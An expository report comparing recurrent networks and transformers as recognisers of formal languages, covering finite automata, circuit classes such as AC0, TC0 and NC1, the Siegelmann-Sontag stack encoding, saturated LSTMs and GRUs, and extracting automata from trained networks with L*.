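# Transformers as recognisers of formal languages: automata theory compared with circuit complexity

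## Languages, recurrent networks, transformers and circuits: the definitions

A formal language is a set of strings, and a recogniser for it is any device that accepts every string in the set and rejects all others. Computer scientists use formal languages to compare models of computation. One kind of machine is more powerful than another if it recognises every language the other does and at least one more. Neural networks can be compared in the same way, since a network that reads a string and outputs yes or no is a recogniser. A network design can recognise a language if some choice of weights makes the network accept exactly the strings in that language.

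*Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (Merrill, 2021) traces the finite automaton back to the artificial neurons that McCulloch and Pitts proposed in 1943, from which Kleene and Minsky developed the theory of regular languages in 1956. Recurrent neural networks closely resemble automata because they read one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. Researchers therefore studied them through the states they pass through as they read a string, an approach this report calls automata analysis. The transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, has no such memory. It processes all positions of the string in parallel, in a fixed number of layers, and theorists have mostly compared it with Boolean circuits of fixed depth. Circuit analysis here means studying a network through the depth, size and gate types of the circuits that compute the same function.

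### Strings, languages and finite automata

An alphabet, written $\Sigma$, is a finite set of symbols, such as {0, 1}, {a, b}, or the word pieces in a language model's vocabulary. A string is a finite sequence of symbols, and $n$ is its length. The set of all strings over the alphabet is $\Sigma^*$, and a language is any subset of it. A network recognises a language if it accepts every string in the language and rejects all others, so a network that answers correctly on only 99.9% of strings recognises a different language.

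The whole inquiry depends on strings having no maximum length, though each one is finite. There are about two million bit strings of length 20 or less, and a large enough lookup table can answer any yes-or-no question about them. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) points out that with any maximum length, every language is finite and many classes that theorists want to distinguish become identical. Real systems do have a maximum length, but the paper argues that unbounded inputs still matter because that maximum keeps growing and some failures derived for unbounded inputs already appear on strings of a few dozen symbols.

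The simplest recogniser of interest is the deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. It consists of an alphabet $\Sigma$, a finite set of states $Q$, a start state $q_0$, a set $F$ of accepting states, and a transition function $\delta$ that gives the next state for each pair of current state and symbol. The machine starts in $q_0$, reads the input from left to right, making one transition per symbol, and accepts if it finishes in a state in $F$.

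Take PARITY, the set of bit strings with an odd number of 1s. Two states are enough:

| State | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
|---|---|---|
| even (start) | even | odd |
| odd (accepting) | odd | even |

On the string 1011 the machine starts in "even", moves to "odd" on the first 1, stays there on the 0, returns to "even" on the next 1 and ends in "odd" on the last. It accepts, and rightly, since 1011 has three 1s. Its memory is a single bit however long the string gets. This kind of work, following the state of a system through a sequence of updates, goes by the name of state tracking. (Conventions vary. Lin and Barcelo (2025), in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, use the name PARITY for strings with an *even* count, which amounts to making the other state the accepting one.)

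A language is regular if some DFA recognises it. By Kleene's theorem, the regular languages are exactly those described by regular expressions. These are built from single symbols by union, concatenation and the star, where $e^*$ means zero or more repetitions of $e$.

Regular languages form the lowest level of the Chomsky hierarchy, which sorts languages by the kind of grammar that generates them. Context-free languages are the next level up. Their grammars rewrite one symbol at a time regardless of its neighbours, and they are recognised by finite automata with a stack, a memory in which only the top item is accessible. Context-sensitive languages are the third level. How their grammars rewrite a symbol can depend on its neighbours, and the machines that recognise them have working memory proportional to the input's length. The highest level contains the languages that an unrestricted Turing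 machine can recognise.

Each level is strictly larger than the one below. The standard example of a language that is context-free but not regular is $a^nb^n$, some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Suppose a DFA with $k$ states recognised it. Among the $k+1$ strings with 0, 1, …, $k$ a's, two must leave the machine in the same state, say those with $i$ and $j$ a's. If the machine accepts $i$ a's followed by $i$ b's, it must then also accept $j$ a's followed by $i$ b's, which is not in the language. Adding a third block gives $a^nb^nc^n$, which is context-sensitive but not context-free. Merrill's intuition is that a stack fails here because each a can match only one other item, so once the machine has matched it with a b, nothing remains to match with a c.

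### The example languages

Eight languages recur throughout the literature, and they are enough to tell most of the models apart.

| Language | Strings that belong to it | Member | Non-member | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | bit strings with an odd number of 1s | 1011 | 1001 | regular |
| $(aa)^*$ | a's only, an even number of them | aaaa | aaa | regular |
| $(ab)^*$ | zero or more copies of ab | abab | abba | regular |
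| $a^nb^n$ | a's, then equally many b's | aabb | aab | context-free |
| MAJORITY | bit strings with more than half 1s | 1011 | 1100 | context-free |
| Dyck-1 | balanced brackets of one kind | `(()())` | `())(` | context-free |
| Dyck-2 | balanced brackets of two kinds | `([])` | `([)]` | context-free |
| S5 word problem | sequences of permutations of five objects that multiply to the identity | swap 1 and 2, swap 1 and 2 | swap 1 and 2, swap 2 and 3 | regular |

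The DFAs for $(aa)^*$ and PARITY both switch between two states, but the languages differ in what determines membership. For $(aa)^*$ it is the length of the string alone, whereas PARITY requires inspecting every bit.

Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 differ in the memory they require. Dyck-1 has one kind of bracket, so a single counter is enough. The machine adds one at each opening bracket, subtracts one at each closing bracket, rejects if the count goes below zero, and accepts if it ends at zero. Dyck-2 has two kinds, so the machine must also store the order in which the brackets opened. After $m$ opening brackets there are $2^m$ possible orders, and each requires a different sequence of closing brackets. Merrill notes that a machine with a fixed number of counters has only polynomially many memory configurations in the length of the input, which is too few to distinguish these orders when $m$ is large.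 Dyck languages matter beyond brackets because, as Chomsky and Schützenberger proved in 1963, every context-free language can be obtained from some Dyck language by intersecting it with a regular language and then replacing each symbol with a fixed string.

The S5 word problem can be pictured as a shell game with five cups. Each symbol of the alphabet is one of the 120 ways of rearranging the cups, and a string belongs to the language if its rearrangements, applied in order, return every cup to its starting position. A DFA for this language needs 120 states, one for each arrangement, and is easy to run. Strobl and colleagues compare the problem to phrases such as "the child of the enemy of Ann", where each relation roughly permutes the possible referents.

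### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network keeps a vector $h_t$, the hidden state, and updates it once for every symbol:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector for the $t$-th symbol, and $f$ is the same function at every step. In the simplest design, $f(h, x) = \tanh(Wh + Ux + b)$, where the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $b$ are learned in training. After the last symbol, a small classifier takes $h_n$ as input and accepts or rejects the string.

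The equation has the same form as a DFA's transition function. It gives the PARITY machine if $h$ is a single bit that starts at 0 and $f$ is exclusive or; on 1011 the hidden state is then 1, 1, 0, 1. Like a DFA, the network processes a string of $n$ symbols by applying $f$ $n$ times in sequence, because each application needs the previous result, and everything it retains about the past has to fit in $h_t$. Unlike a DFA's state, $h_t$ is a vector of numbers and may take infinitely many values, depending on the precision of those numbers.

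### Transformers

A transformer begins with one vector per position, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and each layer replaces them with $n$ new vectors. Learned matrices turn each $x_i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. For position $i$ the layer then computes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad z_i = x_i + W_O\sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad y_i = z_i + F(z_i).$$

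The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well position $j$ matches the query from position $i$, and $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The second formula, softmax, turns the scores into positive weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that add up to 1. The third takes the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by a learned matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to what was already at position $i$. Finally, a small feed-forward network $F$ processes each position separately. Real layers run several of these attentions, called heads, in parallel and add their outputs. They also rescale the vectors at certain points (layer normalisation), a step that some theoretical papers leave out.

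In a transformer, only attention moves information between positions, and the outputs at all positions in a layer can be computed in parallel. The number of layers is fixed, regardless of the input's length. To use a transformer as a recogniser, one usually converts the final vector at the last position to a probability and accepts the input if that probability is at least one half.

Shuffling the input vectors does not change the weighted averages in these formulas. Lin and Barcelo observe that a transformer built from the formulas alone therefore recognises only languages in which every reordering of a member is also a member. PARITY and MAJORITY have this property. The language $(ab)^*$ contains ab but not ba, so such a transformer cannot recognise it.

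Masking is one remedy. Under future masking, position $i$ attends only to positions $j \le i$, or only to $j < i$ in the strict version. Implementations add $-\infty$ to the scores of the excluded positions, which makes their softmax weights zero. Transformers that generate text use future masking because later symbols do not exist when the network predicts the next one.

The other remedy is to add a position encoding to each symbol's vector. The encoding is itself a vector, which depends on $i$ and sometimes also on $n$. The original transformer used sines and cosines of $i$ at different frequencies. Theoretical papers use whatever encoding suits the construction, such as $i/n$, $1/i$ or $(-1)^i$. The choice can determine the result. With $(-1)^i$, for example, a network can check membership in $(ab)^*$ by testing that every a is at an odd position, every b is at an even one, and the last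 symbol is a b (the empty string needs its own rule).

### Three versions of attention

Softmax is awkward to reason about, because of the exponentials and because every position gets some weight, however small. Much of the theory therefore replaces it with an idealisation that puts all the weight on the highest score. Suppose the scores at four positions are 2, 0, 2 and 1:

| Attention | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
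|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Softmax | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Unique hard, leftmost | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unique hard, rightmost | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average hard | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Unique hard attention reads exactly one position and breaks ties by choosing either the leftmost or the rightmost. Average hard attention, which some papers call saturated attention, splits the weight equally among the tied positions. It is the limit of softmax as the scores are scaled up. Multiplying all four scores by 10 already gives positions 1 and 3 weights of about 0.49999 each. The two kinds differ a good deal in power, but the original papers use plain "hard attention" for both. Hahn used it in 2020 for the unique kind, and Pérez and colleagues used it in 2021 for the average kind.

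Unlike unique hard attention, average hard attention can count. Suppose all scores are equal and the value at each position is the input bit. Average hard attention then returns the fraction of 1s, which is 0.75 for 1011, and comparing that fraction with one half decides membership in MAJORITY. Softmax attention gives the same result because equal scores get equal weights, whereas unique hard attention returns a single bit of the input. Of the two idealisations, average hard attention is better supported as a model of real transformers, since Strobl and colleagues cite work arguing that it approximates how trained transformers behave.

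### Precision

How much a network can do also depends on how many bits its numbers have. Three assumptions cover most of the literature.

Under constant precision, every number has the same number of bits at every input length, as on actual hardware. Spreading attention evenly over $n$ positions requires weights of $1/n$, and if the smallest positive number available is $2^{-10}$, those weights round to zero once $n$ passes 2,048. Strobl and colleagues report this as Merrill and Sabharwal's reason for preferring log precision, under which the number of bits grows in proportion to $\log n$. Counting needs roughly that many bits at minimum, because the fraction of 1s in a string of length $n$ can take $n+1$ values, and telling them apart takes at least $\log_2(n+1)$ bits, or about 20 bits for a million symbols.

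Unbounded precision allows exact rational or real numbers. This is mathematically convenient but assumes more than physical hardware can provide, since a single rational number can hold an entire string in its digits (0.1011, for example). Strobl and colleagues warn that this assumption has produced results that make recurrent networks look more powerful than they are in practice. Lin and Barcelo add an intermediate option, polynomial precision, which allows up to about $n^c$ bits for some constant $c$. None of these choices is the "correct" one, and a theorem about transformers is hard to interpret without knowing which it assumes.

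### Circuits

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates. Bits enter at the inputs, each gate computes AND, OR or NOT of the bits on its incoming wires, and one gate supplies the output. A gate's fan-in is the number of wires entering it. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, and its size is the total number of gates and inputs. If all gates work in parallel, depth measures computation time and size measures the amount of hardware.

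A single circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so recognising a language takes a circuit family: one circuit $C_n$ for every length $n$. Many results add a uniformity condition, that one simple algorithm can describe $C_n$ for every $n$. Three classes of languages matter here:

- AC0: families of constant depth and polynomial size, with AND, OR and NOT gates of unlimited fan-in.
- TC0: the same, with majority gates added. A majority gate outputs 1 if at least half of its inputs are 1.
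- NC1: families of polynomial size whose depth grows in proportion to $\log n$, with gates of at most two inputs.

PARITY on four bits illustrates the differences. The first method uses exclusive or, built from two-input gates as ($x$ OR $y$) AND NOT ($x$ AND $y$). It combines bits 1 and 2, combines bits 3 and 4, then combines the two results. On 1011 the two halves give 1 and 0, so the output is 1. This takes 12 gates at depth 6. Each doubling of the input adds one more level of exclusive ors, so the depth grows like $\log n$, and PARITY is in NC1.

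A constant-depth circuit can instead use one AND gate for each of the eight four-bit strings with an odd number of 1s, and feed all eight into an OR gate. This design has depth 3 at every input length $n$, but it needs $2^{n-1}$ AND gates, or about 550 billion at 40 bits. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in the early 1980s that no design using these gates can compute PARITY with constant depth and polynomial size, so PARITY is not in AC0.

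Majority gates remove the difficulty. Padding the inputs of a majority gate with constant 0s or 1s turns it into a test for "at least $k$ ones". A four-bit string then has an odd number of 1s exactly when it has at least one and not at least two, or at least three and not at least four. That circuit has depth 4 at any length, and the number of gates grows only in proportion to $n$. MAJORITY itself, which Strobl and colleagues also give as a classic example of a language outside AC0, needs just one majority gate and some negations. (The negations are there because the gate fires on a tie and the language excludes ties: one asks whether at least half the bits are 0, and inverts the answer.)

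The classes form a chain,

$$\text{AC0} \subsetneq \text{TC0} \subseteq \text{NC1},$$

and PARITY shows that the first inclusion is strict. Most complexity theorists believe that the second is strict as well, but a proof has been missing for decades. It was still missing from *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website of the theorems that an OpenAI model had produced by October 7, 2026; the list has 40 families of results in theoretical computer science, and a separation of TC0 from NC1 is not among them. The gap matters for automata because NC1 contains every regular language, while nobody knows whether TC0 does. Any claim that some regular language lies outside TC0 is therefore conditional on the two classes being different.

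This chain does not follow the order of the Chomsky hierarchy. MAJORITY is not regular, yet it is in TC0. The S5 word problem is regular but lies outside TC0 unless TC0 = NC1. A language can therefore be easy for a machine that reads left to right and hard for a device of fixed depth, or the reverse.

### What an architecture can express and what training finds

An architecture can express a language if some setting of the weights lets the network recognise it for strings of every length. Researchers prove this by specifying such weights, and call the result a lower bound on the architecture's power. An upper bound shows that no setting of the weights lets the network recognise a given language. Neither kind of proof involves training. Learnability instead concerns whether a particular training procedure, given a finite sample of strings, finds weights that work, including on strings longer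 than any in the sample.

If no weights make a transformer recognise a language, training cannot find them, so Strobl and colleagues call expressivity a prerequisite for trainability. Expressivity does not guarantee trainability, and PARITY is again the example. Their survey includes a construction by Chiang and Cholak (2022) of a softmax transformer that recognises PARITY with the position encodings $i/n$ and $(-1)^i$. It also cites experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues (2020) in which transformers failed to learn PARITY on strings of 2 to 50 bits. An upper bound on expressivity also does not imply that training will visibly fail, since a network may fit every string up to some length without recognising the language.

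The same gap exists for automata, whose expressive power is not in doubt. One can always build a DFA that fits a finite sample of correctly labelled strings by giving every prefix in the sample its own state, but this DFA memorises the sample and will not generalise. The smallest DFA consistent with the data is more likely to generalise. However, finding it is NP-hard, as Gold proved in 1978 and Merrill recounts.

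## Recurrent networks as automata

A recurrent network's update works like a transition function, so the network differs from a DFA only in that its hidden vector $h_t$ may take infinitely many values. If $h_t$ takes only finitely many values over all strings, the network is a DFA and its language is regular. If the number of values grows with the length of the string, the network may be able to recognise non-regular languages. Which ones it can recognise depends largely on the precision of the numbers in $h_t$.

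### Nerve nets and finite automata

The comparison between recurrent networks and automata is as old as artificial neurons. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, treated a neuron as a device that either fires or stays silent at each step. They showed that propositional logic describes the behaviour of nets of such neurons, with some extra apparatus for recurrent nets, which contain loops. Kleene (1951), in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, defined an event as, in effect, a set of input histories. He proved that the events a net can report by firing a certain neuron are exactly the regular events, now called regular languages. Minsky's 1967 textbook put the result in terms of machines, stating that every finite-state machine can be simulated by some neural net. The chapter *Minsky's neural automata* in Forcada's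 online book describes this theorem as crucial to the field connecting neural networks with formal languages.

A net of $N$ all-or-none neurons has at most $2^N$ firing patterns, so it is a DFA with at most $2^N$ states.

The other direction needs a construction. The obvious idea is one neuron per state, but it already fails on PARITY. The next state is "odd" when exactly one of two things holds, that the current state is "odd" or that the symbol is 1, and no single threshold on a weighted sum computes exclusive or. The remedy is one neuron for each *pair* of state and symbol. The neuron (odd, 1) should fire when the machine was in "odd" and has just read a 1. The machine was in "odd" if (even, 1) or (odd, 0) fired one step earlier. Only one pair neuron fires at a time, so (odd, 1) can add 1 for the symbol and 1 for either of those neurons, and fire if the total reaches 2. On 1011 the neurons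 (even, 1), (odd, 0), (odd, 1) and (even, 1) fire in turn. The last of these takes the machine to "odd", so the net accepts. (The first step needs an extra neuron to mark the start of the string.)

Siegelmann (1996) proved that recurrent networks can be at least as strong as finite automata without exact thresholds, using any activation function whose left and right limits exist and differ.

### A stack inside one number

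Neurons that output fractions can do far more. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, studied networks with rational weights whose units apply the function

$$\sigma(x) = \min\big(1, \max(0, x)\big)$$

to a weighted sum of the previous outputs. They proved that such networks are Turing-complete, meaning that for every Turing machine some network of fixed size computes the same function.

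The proof begins by representing a Turing machine's tape as two stacks, a standard technique in which one stack holds the part to the left of the head and the other holds the part to the right. Moving the head pops a symbol from one stack and pushes it onto the other. The machine's finite control is an automaton, so a construction like Minsky's can simulate it. The remaining problem is to store a stack of any height in a single unit.

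Siegelmann and Sontag did this in base 4. Bit $b$ becomes the digit $2b+1$, so 0 becomes 1 and 1 becomes 3. A stack with $b_1$ on top, then $b_2$ and so on, becomes the number

$$q = \sum_{i} \frac{2b_i+1}{4^i},$$

and an empty stack is 0. The stack 1,0 is therefore $3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16$, or 0.31 in base 4. Every stack operation is then a little arithmetic:

| Operation | Formula | Result for the stack 1,0 |
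|---|---|---|
| push 0 | $q/4 + 1/4$ | 29/64, the stack 0,1,0 |
| push 1 | $q/4 + 3/4$ | 61/64, the stack 1,1,0 |
| read the top | $\sigma(4q-2)$ | $\sigma(5/4) = 1$ |
| pop | $4q - 2\,\text{top} - 1$ | $13/4 - 3 = 1/4$, the stack 0 |
| test for non-empty | $\sigma(4q)$ | $\sigma(13/4) = 1$ |

Leaving the digits 0 and 2 unused creates a gap between the values of stacks with different top symbols. In ordinary binary, a stack holding a single 1 would be 0.1, or one half, while a 0 above a long run of 1s would be 0.0111…1, which can be arbitrarily close to one half. No continuous function with a fixed slope could distinguish the two tops. In the base-4 code, every stack with 0 on top lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and every stack with 1 on top is at least 3/4, so one unit can read the top exactly. An empty stack also has a different value from a stack of 0s, which it would not in binary.

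The network must also choose among these operations, depending on the control state. This seems to require multiplying $q$ by an $r$ that is either 0 or 1, which units that only add cannot do directly. Pollack had conjectured that networks need multiplication to be universal. Siegelmann and Sontag avoided it with the identity $rq = \sigma(q + r - 1)$. If $r$ is 1, the unit outputs $q$, and if $r$ is 0, the sum is at most zero, so $\sigma$ outputs 0.

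Their network takes four steps for each step of the Turing machine, and by their estimate 1,058 units are enough for a universal machine. Siegelmann (1993), in *Foundations of Recurrent Neural Networks*, cut this to 886 units and one step per machine step. The thesis also classifies networks by the kind of numbers allowed as weights:

| Weights | Languages, with no time limit | Languages, in polynomial time |
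|---|---|---|
| integers | regular | regular |
| rationals | all that a Turing machine can decide | P |
| reals | all languages | P/poly |

P contains the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, and P/poly contains those that polynomial-size circuit families solve with no uniformity condition. Circuits are relevant to networks with real weights because a real number has infinitely many digits, so one weight can encode a separate circuit for every input length. With integer weights, the units output only 0 or 1, so the network is again an all-or-none net.

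### What finite precision destroys

The theorem is correct, but it assumes more computation time and numerical precision than trained networks have. Its network reads the whole input and then computes for as long as it needs, whereas recurrent networks in practice perform one update per symbol. Its encoding also requires high precision. Pushing 0 repeatedly gives 1/4, 5/16, 21/64 and so on, converging on 1/3, and going from 15 zeros to 16 changes the number by only $4^{-16}$, about two parts in ten billion. In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) estimated that a 32-bit number can hold roughly 15 pushed zeros. They also thought that gradient descent was unlikely to find such a delicate construction. Merrill's 2021 survey attributes this to the fact that a slight change to the weights ruins the encoding,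 which places the solution in a steep valley of the weight space that gradient descent tends to miss.

Assuming finite precision is no more helpful. If each of $k$ units has $b$ bits, the network has at most $2^{bk}$ states and is a DFA. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that, with finite precision, one-layer networks with ReLU units, which output $\max(0,x)$, have exactly the same power as DFAs, as do GRUs, a design described below. With arbitrary precision, the same ReLU networks are at least as powerful as an automaton with a stack. But even with finite precision, ten units of 32 bits allow $2^{320}$ states. A bound that large doesn't explain how the network works, and it puts every recurrent design in the same class.

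Weiss and colleagues also use the term "finite precision" but count ReLU networks as *stronger* than finite automata. The two papers do not really conflict, because Weiss and colleagues in effect let a unit hold ever larger whole numbers, as a counter does, but not ever finer fractions. This is closer to log precision than to a fixed number of bits.

### Saturated networks

Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, gave this looser idea an exact form. Take a network with weights $\theta$ that outputs a probability $p_\theta(x)$ for each string $x$. Multiply all the weights by $N$ and let $N$ grow. The network accepts the language $L$ asymptotically if, for every string,

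$$\lim_{N\to\infty} p_{N\theta}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & x \in L \\ 0 & x \notin L. \end{cases}$$

Later papers call the limiting network *saturated*. Scaling pushes the logistic function, which most gates use, to 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, and pushes tanh to 1 or −1. (Merrill's survey sets aside inputs of exactly zero.) No unit with such an activation can hold 13/16 in the limit, so the stack encoding no longer works. The network also makes only one update per symbol.

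If a network accepts a language asymptotically, then for any given length, finite weights are enough to classify all shorter strings correctly. There are only finitely many such strings, so some large enough finite $N$ gives the right answer on all of them.

Merrill measures memory by *state complexity*, the number of values the hidden vector can take in the limit, over all strings of length $n$. In the simplest recurrent network, which uses tanh, each of the $k$ units ends up at 1 or −1. The hidden vector can therefore take at most $2^k$ values however long the string is, so the saturated network is a finite automaton. Conversely, the pair construction above shows that such a network can simulate any finite automaton, so these networks accept exactly the regular languages.

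Two more elaborate designs were for years the standard choices in language processing, and practitioners treated them as nearly interchangeable. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) and long short-term memory (LSTM) both use gates, vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step. Their central updates are

$$\text{GRU:}\quad h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1-z_t)\odot u_t, \qquad\qquad \text{LSTM:}\quad c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t,$$

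where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $z_t$, $f_t$ and $i_t$ are gates, and $u_t$ and $\tilde c_t$ are outputs of tanh.

In a saturated GRU, each gate is 0 or 1, and each entry of $u_t$ is 1 or −1. Each unit starts at 0, and at each step it either keeps its old value or replaces it with 1 or −1. It therefore has three possible values, so the GRU is finite-state too.

The LSTM has separate forget and input gates, $f$ and $i$, where the GRU has a single gate. It can set both to 1, which keeps the old value and adds 1 or −1 to it. With $f=1$ and $i=0$ the value stays the same, and with both gates at 0 it resets to zero. Each entry of $c_t$ is therefore an integer counter. To recognise $a^nb^n$, one entry adds 1 at every a and subtracts 1 at every b, giving 1, 2, 1, 0 on aabb, while other units check that no a follows a b. After $n$ symbols a counter lies between $-n$ and $n$, so $k$ counters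 have at most $(2n+1)^k$ joint values, which Merrill writes as $O(n^k)$ for fixed $k$. Storing one configuration takes about $k \log_2 n$ bits.

A counter machine is a finite automaton with a fixed number of counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. Weiss and colleagues had already shown that an LSTM can simulate a simplified version. Counter machines do not fit neatly into the Chomsky hierarchy. Two counters suffice for $a^nb^nc^n$, which is not context-free: the first goes up on a and down on b, and the second goes up on b and down on c. But no number of counters suffices for the context-free language of palindromes with a marked centre, such as abxba, for the same reason that none suffices for Dyck-2. A machine with four states and two counters has at most $4 \times 25^2 = 2{,}500$ configurations after 12 symbols, but there are 4,096 strings of 12 a's and b's. Two of these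 strings must therefore leave the machine in the same configuration, so it accepts the same continuations after both, although each should be followed only by the marker and its own reversal. With more states or counters, the same problem occurs on longer strings.

The LSTM is strictly more powerful than the GRU. Its power lies somewhere between that of the simplified counter machines and Merrill's upper bound, the class of languages that a device can recognise in one pass with logarithmic memory. Calling the LSTM a counter machine is therefore a slight overstatement. An earlier version of Merrill's paper gave the counter languages as the upper bound, but Merrill revised it because the claim depends on the definition of a counter language.

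### Do trained networks count?

Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with one layer of ten units, to recognise $a^nb^n$ for $n$ up to 100. The LSTM worked up to $n=256$. The GRU failed within its training range, where it also accepted strings with one extra b once $n$ exceeded 38. On 1,000 test strings with $n$ up to 200 and block lengths differing by at most a few symbols, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87.0%. On $a^nb^nc^n$, after training up to $n=50$, they scored 98.6% and 86.9%.

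Plots of the LSTM's activations show that particular units rise during the a's and fall during the b's. The count is slightly off because the gates of a trained network never quite reach 0 or 1. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a unit that rises by 0.99 for each a and falls by 0.98 for each b. After 100 a's and 100 b's, its value is 1 instead of 0, and one more b would bring it almost back to 0. This kind of error is consistent with the LSTM's behaviour past $n=256$, where it rejected $a^nb^n$ and accepted $a^nb^{n+1}$.

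Merrill trained a simple recurrent network, a GRU and an LSTM, each with only two hidden units, to predict the next symbol of $a^nb^nc$ for $n$ from 5 to 1,000. All three generalised to $n$ between 2,000 and 2,200 with at least 99.9% accuracy, although according to the theory the simple network and the GRU should not be able to do this. When Merrill added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the hidden values, accuracy fell to 49.9% for the simple network and 53.9% for the GRU, but stayed at 99.9% for the LSTM.

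A GRU can count, but only by using fine differences between values inside a bounded range. Weiss and colleagues describe doing this by dividing a unit's value by a constant at each symbol, which has the same weakness as the stack encoding. Merrill suspects that the GRU failed in one study and succeeded in the other because of the training objective, since predicting every next symbol gives a network much more guidance than one yes or no per string. Saturation seems to predict which solutions are robust better than it predicts which ones training can find.

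### State complexity and attention

Merrill applied the same measure to attention. In the limit, softmax attention becomes average hard attention. The analysis assumes that the vector at each position takes finitely many values.

| Saturated network | Possible values at length $n$ | Bits to store one |
|---|---|---|
| simple recurrent network, GRU | constant | constant |
| LSTM with $k$ cells | $O(n^k)$ | $O(\log n)$ |
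| recurrent network with a stack | $2^{\Theta(n)}$ | $O(n)$ |
| attention, the vectors at all positions | $2^{\Theta(n)}$ | $O(n)$ |
| attention, one output vector | $O(n^2)$ | $O(\log n)$ |

Here $2^{\Theta(n)}$ means exponential in $n$. Attention reaches this count when each position's vector copies its symbol, which gives $|\Sigma|^n$ combinations. The last row is easiest to check for a single entry that is 0 or 1 at every position. If attention averages over $m$ tied positions and $l$ of them hold a 1, the result is $l/m$, and there are at most about $n^2$ such fractions. An output vector with several entries can take more values, but still only polynomially many. If one position always has the uniquely highest score, the number of values is constant.

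Merrill read the exponential figure as a strength because it would explain why attention helps with translation, which requires remembering a whole sentence. But the figure is almost uninformative about what a network can recognise. There are only $|\Sigma|^n$ strings of length $n$, so no network can have more states than that. An automaton whose state is the entire input so far can recognise any language, given a suitable set of accepting states, so the bound excludes no language. Transformers have trouble with PARITY even though it needs only two states.

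Attention's single output vector is small enough to be informative, but it isn't a state, because it doesn't determine the next output. A recurrent network computes $h_{t+1}$ from $h_t$ and the next symbol, whereas attention computes its next output by applying a new query to the vectors at all earlier positions. Those vectors together form a complete state, but treating them as the state doesn't rule out any language.

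Even without attention, the number of states can be a poor guide to what a network can recognise. A convolutional network slides a window of fixed width along the string and keeps the largest response of each filter. Merrill shows that its saturated version has a constant number of states but cannot recognise $a^*ba^*$, the strings of a's with exactly one b, because two b's too far apart to share a window produce the same maxima as one. As with attention, recognition depends on how the network combines information across positions, which the number of states does not measure.

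An experiment on reversing binary strings also supports this. Merrill trained networks on strings of about 10 bits and tested them on about 50. Adding attention to an LSTM raised the best accuracy at the training length from 94.0% to 100%, but at the longer length the two networks scored 51.7% and 51.6%, hardly better than guessing. In an earlier study by Hao and colleagues, a network with a stack, which has the same exponential state complexity as attention, scored 100% on the longer strings. Two years after Merrill's experiment, Merrill's survey still listed the memory of transformers as an open question.

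### Reading the automaton out of a trained network

Besides counting a recurrent network's states, one can try to extract the automaton itself. Finding the smallest DFA that fits a given sample is NP-hard, but in 1987 Angluin showed that the task becomes tractable if the learner can question a teacher. In Angluin's algorithm, L*, the learner makes two kinds of query. In a *membership query*, it asks whether a string is in the language. In an *equivalence query*, it proposes a DFA, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a string on which the DFA is wrong. L* finds the smallest correct DFA in time polynomial in its number of states and the length of the counterexamples.

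L* learns PARITY in one round. It first queries the empty string (rejected), 0 (rejected) and 1 (accepted). So far 0 behaves like the empty string but 1 does not, so L* adds a second state for 1. It then queries 10 (accepted, like 1) and 11 (rejected, like the empty string). Every transition now leads to a known state, so L* proposes a two-state DFA, which is correct. If the DFA had been wrong, L* would have taken a suffix of the counterexample and tested it after every known prefix to separate states that it had wrongly merged.

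Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, made a trained network the teacher. Membership queries are easy, since one runs the network on the string. Equivalence queries are hard. With exact rational numbers they are impossible in general: a network could simulate a Turing machine as it reads and accept once the machine halts, so checking it against the DFA that rejects everything would solve the halting problem. Weiss and colleagues therefore approximate. They divide the space of hidden vectors into regions, treat each region as one state, and compare the resulting coarse automaton with the DFA that L* proposes:

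1. Start with all hidden vectors in a single region.
2. Explore the coarse automaton and the proposed DFA side by side, shortest strings first, noting which DFA state goes with each region.
3. If the network and the DFA disagree on a string along the way, return that string to L* as a counterexample.
4. If one region matches two different DFA states, find a suffix that the DFA accepts from one state and rejects from the other. Run the network on the strings that led to the region, each followed by that suffix. If the network contradicts the DFA, return the offending string. Otherwise the region is too coarse, so split it in two and start exploring again.
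5. If the exploration ends without a conflict, accept the DFA.

To split a region, the method fits a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary with as wide a margin as possible. With a single region for everything, the method would accept a trivial DFA at once, so it is given one accepted and one rejected string at the start and makes the first split much finer. Every counterexample is a string on which the network and the proposed DFA differ, so each state of the final DFA reflects something in the network's behaviour.

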